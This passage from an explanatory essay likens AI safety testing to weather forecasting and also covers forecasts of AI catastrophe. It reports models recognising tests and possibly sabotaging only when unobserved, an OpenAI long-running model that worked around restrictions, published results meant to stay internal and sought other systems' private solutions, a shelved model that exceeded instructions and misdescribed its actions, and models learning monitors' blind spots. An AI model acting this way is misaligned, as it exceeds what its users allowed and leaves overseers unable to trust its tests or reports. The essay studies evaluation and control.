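
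### What realistic test data can fix

Realistic data can remove the clues that come from a test's format and wording. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tried this for coding assistants in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They simulated an assistant working inside an AI company, using tasks taken from their own staff's real sessions. When models saw a real session beside a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

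Souly and colleagues also wrote scenarios that gave models opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. The models still found these more test-like than real sessions, although the same software produced both. The task itself was now the clue that the scenario was a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended on whether a task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

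Souly and colleagues say this may be unavoidable, because developers probably do not yet give models such high-stakes work, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test. They point out that the test would still be representative if a model were equally suspicious of the same tasks in real use. But if companies made such work routine, models might stop being suspicious, and the old results would no longer apply.

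The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They caution that a model might attempt sabotage only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

Developers could also accidentally make silent recognition harder to find. In this study, the AI model running the test could go back and try another approach if the model under test mentioned being tested. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may select conversations where recognition goes unnoticed, rather than conversations without it. They expect the effect to be small with current models.

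Real conversations also contain few of the situations that matter most. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Conversations with an old model also cannot show how people will use abilities that only the new model has.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026 with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is well known in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company let its own staff use the model in a limited, monitored way.

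Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it was told to report some results only inside the company, but it followed the public project's rules and published them. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other people had already copied the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour.

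Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. If a model has a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action in each hour of work, a one-hour test will reveal a problem only once in 1,000 runs. Over 100 hours, the chance is

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

A forecaster could make this adjustment in advance if the hourly risk stayed the same, but the risk may rise as the model learns which attempts fail.

A new generation of AI models is somewhat like a change of climate. When the climate warms, a base rate calculated from old records underestimates the chance of a heatwave. Rules drawn from experience can fail too, but the equations of motion and heat still hold, so a physical model of the weather remains useful. OpenAI had a rule drawn from experience, that models gave up when they met a restriction, but no equivalent equations to use if it failed. A developer can also replace a model within months, while the climate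 shifts over decades.

Somebody might have predicted the direction of this change, because a model trained to overcome obstacles could easily treat a restriction as another obstacle. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in the newsletter thezvi that some readers asked what part of the incident was unexpected. Their reaction would be better evidence that the incident was predictable if they had written down a probability beforehand.

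### Tests made from past failures

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, gave users more control, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

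Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the incidents, but argued it had not dealt with the cause. He doubted that forgetfulness explained much of the behaviour and thought the model's goals were overriding its instructions. In his view, developers who repeatedly patch the latest failure are "sitting on a time bomb", because a more capable model will find other ways to do the same thing.

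The replay cannot settle this disagreement, because OpenAI developed the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed. The Princeton meteorologists made a similar mistake when they tuned their models to the Thanksgiving storm of 1950. OpenAI could build its tests from only some kinds of incident and see whether a model that improves on those tests also stops causing the other kinds. If only the tested behaviour improves, Mowshowitz is probably right.

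OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Comparing test results with behaviour in real use is the right check, but the company gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from closer monitoring.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

A weather forecast does not affect whether a storm arrives. People who are warned may board up their windows to reduce the damage, but meteorologists can still measure the wind. An AI developer who receives a bad forecast, however, can prevent the event it describes.

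OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it scrapped the release because of safety concerns from internal testing, according to the Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done, as IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

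*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without help. Withholding the model is reasonable if the tests are even roughly right. But nobody will learn how often it would have misbehaved with the public, so the forecast of misbehaviour cannot count as a success or a false alarm.

This leaves a gap in the record. Suppose that developers test 100 models, withhold the ten that do badly and release the rest:

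| | Serious misbehaviour in use | No serious misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad forecast, withheld | ? | ? | 10 |
| Good forecast, released | 3 | 87 | 90 |

Gilbert's first score leaves out the 87 correct forecasts of good behaviour. If eight of the ten withheld models would have misbehaved, the score is 8 ÷ (8 + 2 + 3), or 0.62. If only one would have, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 9 + 3), or 0.08. The same record is therefore consistent with both a good test and a nearly useless one. Finley's critics could calculate his score only because his warnings did not affect whether tornadoes occurred.

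Choosing which models to release also distorts the part of the record that remains. Two versions of a model might both deceive users in 30 of every 100,000 conversations, but by chance a test puts one at 20 and the other at 40, and the developer releases the first. Its measured rate in use will probably be close to 30, so the forecast will look too optimistic, even though the test was right on average.

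Retraining a model after a bad test result makes it harder to check the original forecast. If the model then behaves well, either the retraining worked or the forecast of bad behaviour was wrong. Repeating the test is also less informative if the developer trained the model to pass it.

### Filling the gap

A limited release can provide some of the missing outcomes. Developers could let a small group use a model they have doubts about under close monitoring, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and compare its behaviour with a forecast made beforehand. But staff are not typical users, and a small group would see few rare failures. The published results also show that even limited use can have effects outside the company. When the American weather offices practised probability forecasts in private, a bad forecast could do no harm outside the office.

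A developer could also keep a model it had decided not to release and run it on later conversations in a simulation. This would show whether the original tests had exaggerated the problem, but only by comparing one forecast with another, since no real user would reply to the model.

Banks have a similar gap in their records because they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. A bank can fill this gap by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting some losses. AI developers could do the same for mild faults, such as asking for needless confirmation, by releasing some borderline versions to randomly chosen users. Doing this would be reckless for faults that could seriously harm someone.

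Developers could record one forecast for releasing a model unchanged and another for releasing it after a particular repair, then score the forecast for the option they chose. If they also published the test results of models they withheld, outsiders would at least know how many outcomes were missing from the record.

### Control instead of prediction

John von Neumann, who started the Princeton forecasting project, hoped computers would eventually help people control the weather as well as predict it. The weather's sensitivity to small changes limits forecasts, but it might also make the weather easier to control if people knew which changes to make.

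Some people argue more generally that engineers who can alter a system have less need to predict its behaviour. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can keep it upright by correcting each small tilt, without knowing where it would fall if left alone. Good pinball players cannot predict a long series of bounces, so they keep the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it. Similarly, a developer who can watch an AI agent and stop it quickly does not need to know everything it might do.

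A good argument for monitoring is that it can limit harm even when the developer can't predict exactly how often a model will attempt harmful actions. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in one of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor stops 99% of these attempts. Harm then occurs in one of every 100,000 tasks. If a new model makes ten times as many attempts, a monitor that stops 99.9% of them keeps the harm at the same level.

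But the developer still has to predict how often the monitor will fail, including on new kinds of attempts. OpenAI warns that a model working for long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots. The monitor's past success rate would then be a poor forecast, for the same reason that a test score is a poor forecast if the model recognises the test.

Engineers also need predictions to find out whether their attempts at control work. From 1962 to 1983, the American programme Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into their clouds. Some of the treated storms weakened, but scientists later found that untreated hurricanes often changed in the same way. Without a good forecast of what each storm would have done untreated, they could not attribute the weakening to the treatment. AI developers can make this comparison more easily by running the old and new versions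 of a model on the same tasks. If they have withheld the old version, they can do this only in tests or simulations.

Control can greatly reduce the need for prediction when someone can see failures and correct them before they do much damage. A person balancing a broom, for example, can see it start to tilt and move their hand to correct it. If a model hides its failures, or if a single failure could do irreversible harm, developers need a forecast before they let the model act.

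## Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Many people have heard forecasts of the largest and least reversible AI failure, a catastrophe that kills much or all of humanity. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38–51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Meteorologists would judge such forecasts by how well they have scored in the past, which is hard to do for an event that has never happened.

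### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records on mostly short-term questions about politics and economics. They worked in teams and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

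Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it asked forecasters to predict the other participants' answers and gave the best scores to those who came closest. Those with the best scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because the method tests knowledge of other forecasters, not AI. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and many of them already knew each other's views.

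*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the superforecasters or the experts. Their disagreement was about more than how soon AI would become powerful. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

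### Whether the numbers mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of AI catastrophe. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a trusted model or a good track record, all of which weather forecasters have.

An insurer predicts car accidents by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

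Forecasters also have no trusted model of AI catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts. Without anything similar for AI, forecasters have to guess, and even experts' guesses vary widely. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

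The remaining reason to trust such a forecast is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we would not believe a forecast of an alien landing just because the forecaster was good at predicting elections. They also argue that a track record of realistic length could not show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better using the log score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

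But this calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as competing weather forecasters do, the questions they agreed on would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. So a record can expose this kind of exaggeration, at least for events common enough to supply 1,000 cases. It is harder to answer the objection that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

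Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards higher numbers. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. A proper scoring rule rewards them for stating the average, about 5%. But that is also the probability they should act on, given their beliefs, so the rule has not made them exaggerate.

Molly Hickman, who had analysed the tournament's data, replied that stating probabilities is still useful. People make claims about the future anyway, and different readers take a word like "negligible" to mean very different things. Numbers also make it possible to see who keeps being surprised. In Hickman's example, someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the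 risk of catastrophe to one in 1,000. But these numbers contradict each other:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The risk of an attack followed by a catastrophe is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's figure for the total risk. This mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and they recommend policies that would help whether the risk is high or low. But they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The objection seems right, since the lack of a reliable forecast is not evidence that the risk is small.

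### The first scores

By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
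| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have been wrong about all four outcomes. If the four count as only one independent result, the experts' advantage is closer to a factor of three.

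The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, much as the average of a weather ensemble usually has a smaller error than a single run. Weak evidence suggested that these medians beat the forecast of no change, but they did not beat the trend forecast.

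The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to how worried they were about the distant future. The correlations were all close to zero. The results therefore don't support trusting the superforecasters' low estimates because of their good records, or the experts' high estimates because they did better on AI. However, 38 questions are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

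### What one event can show

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and another gives 10%. If the century passes without one, the first will have given a 99% chance to what happened and the second 90%:

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now favour the first by only 52% to 48%. A catastrophe would favour the second by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

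Lesser events could show much sooner which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose they also disagree about 32 possible, independent accidents, with the first forecaster giving each a 1% chance and the second 10%. If none happens, the evidence favours the first by 1.1³², or about 21 to one. The number of accidents is close to the 30 failure-free tests that the 3/N rule requires to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

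A fair test needs more cases, because an accident or two could happen even if the first forecaster is right. With 61 possible accidents, the first forecaster gets the better log score if no more than two happen, and otherwise the second does. Whichever forecaster is right, this test picks the wrong one less than 5% of the time. But that error rate assumes the accidents are independent, which they would not be if they all involved the same few AI models.

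### Forecasts of warning signs

Forecasters could instead score predictions of events that would make a catastrophe more or less likely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to look for such events. By the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

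The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

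A single sign can still matter a great deal to one person. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a very reassuring result. If it comes, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal today's forecast:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Deciding whom to trust about a catastrophe by how well they predict its warning signs requires assuming that people who predict the signs well also know what would follow them. Suppose two forecasters both give a sign a 50% chance of appearing, and both think a catastrophe is impossible without it. If the sign appeared, one thinks the chance of a catastrophe would be 20%, and the other thinks it would be 0.2%. Their overall forecasts of a catastrophe are therefore 10% and 0.1%, but they will get the same score for predicting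 the sign.

The sceptics and the worried group both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group gave it 88%. They disagreed mainly about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

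Meteorologists can check both steps, because they have seen many falling barometers and many gales. Checking only the easier step could mislead. In the experiment with withheld hurricanes, the model trained without strong hurricanes predicted ordinary weather about as well as the other models but failed on the strongest storms. Forecasts of warning signs are still worth scoring, because someone who is repeatedly wrong about them probably misunderstands something important about AI, though a good score is weaker evidence about the catastrophe itself.

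### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts, from a survey in May and June 2026, of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
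|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

At most one of these columns can ever be scored, because only one of the scenarios can happen.

The panel also forecast a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, so here the superforecasters were more worried. People will be able to score these forecasts, but one outcome will reveal little about which group forecasts better. If the event happens, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 70 to 62.

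The panel may also be underestimating AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median forecast in an April and May survey was that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

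Readers also need to know exactly what a panel was asked. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of one question. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later answer, but had reported the results as ordinary probabilities.

Definitions differ even more between surveys. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 without further precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms, so these figures are not directly comparable with the panel's.

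They also do not show how likely it is that at least one of these catastrophes will happen. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the answer would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If the same events would cause all 18, it could be as low as 10%. Rain forecasters in St Louis often overlooked the same distinction.

### Chaos and superintelligence

Some people who fear a catastrophe expect that a superintelligent AI could predict human behaviour well enough to manipulate or defeat us. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos, the rapid growth of small errors that Lorenz found in his simulated weather, limits the predictions of any intelligence. Even perfect instruments would leave some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and in a chaotic system this uncertainty eventually grows large enough to matter.

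Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely over a long time. They acknowledge that single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions but not others, and that nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. An AI might still predict how people usually behave without predicting what one person will do, just as climatologists can describe a typical January without forecasting the weather on a particular day.

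One critic replies that the argument proves too much, because humans also live among chaotic systems and still make successful plans. The important question is how many predictable patterns we have not yet found, which we do not learn from chaos theory.

An AI could outsmart people without perfect predictions if its predictions were better than theirs. A general with a reliable five-day weather forecast has an advantage over an enemy with a two-day forecast, even though neither can predict the weather a month ahead. The limits that chaos places on prediction are therefore a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI plans for every human reaction years ahead, but only a weak reason to expect that people would win a conflict with it.
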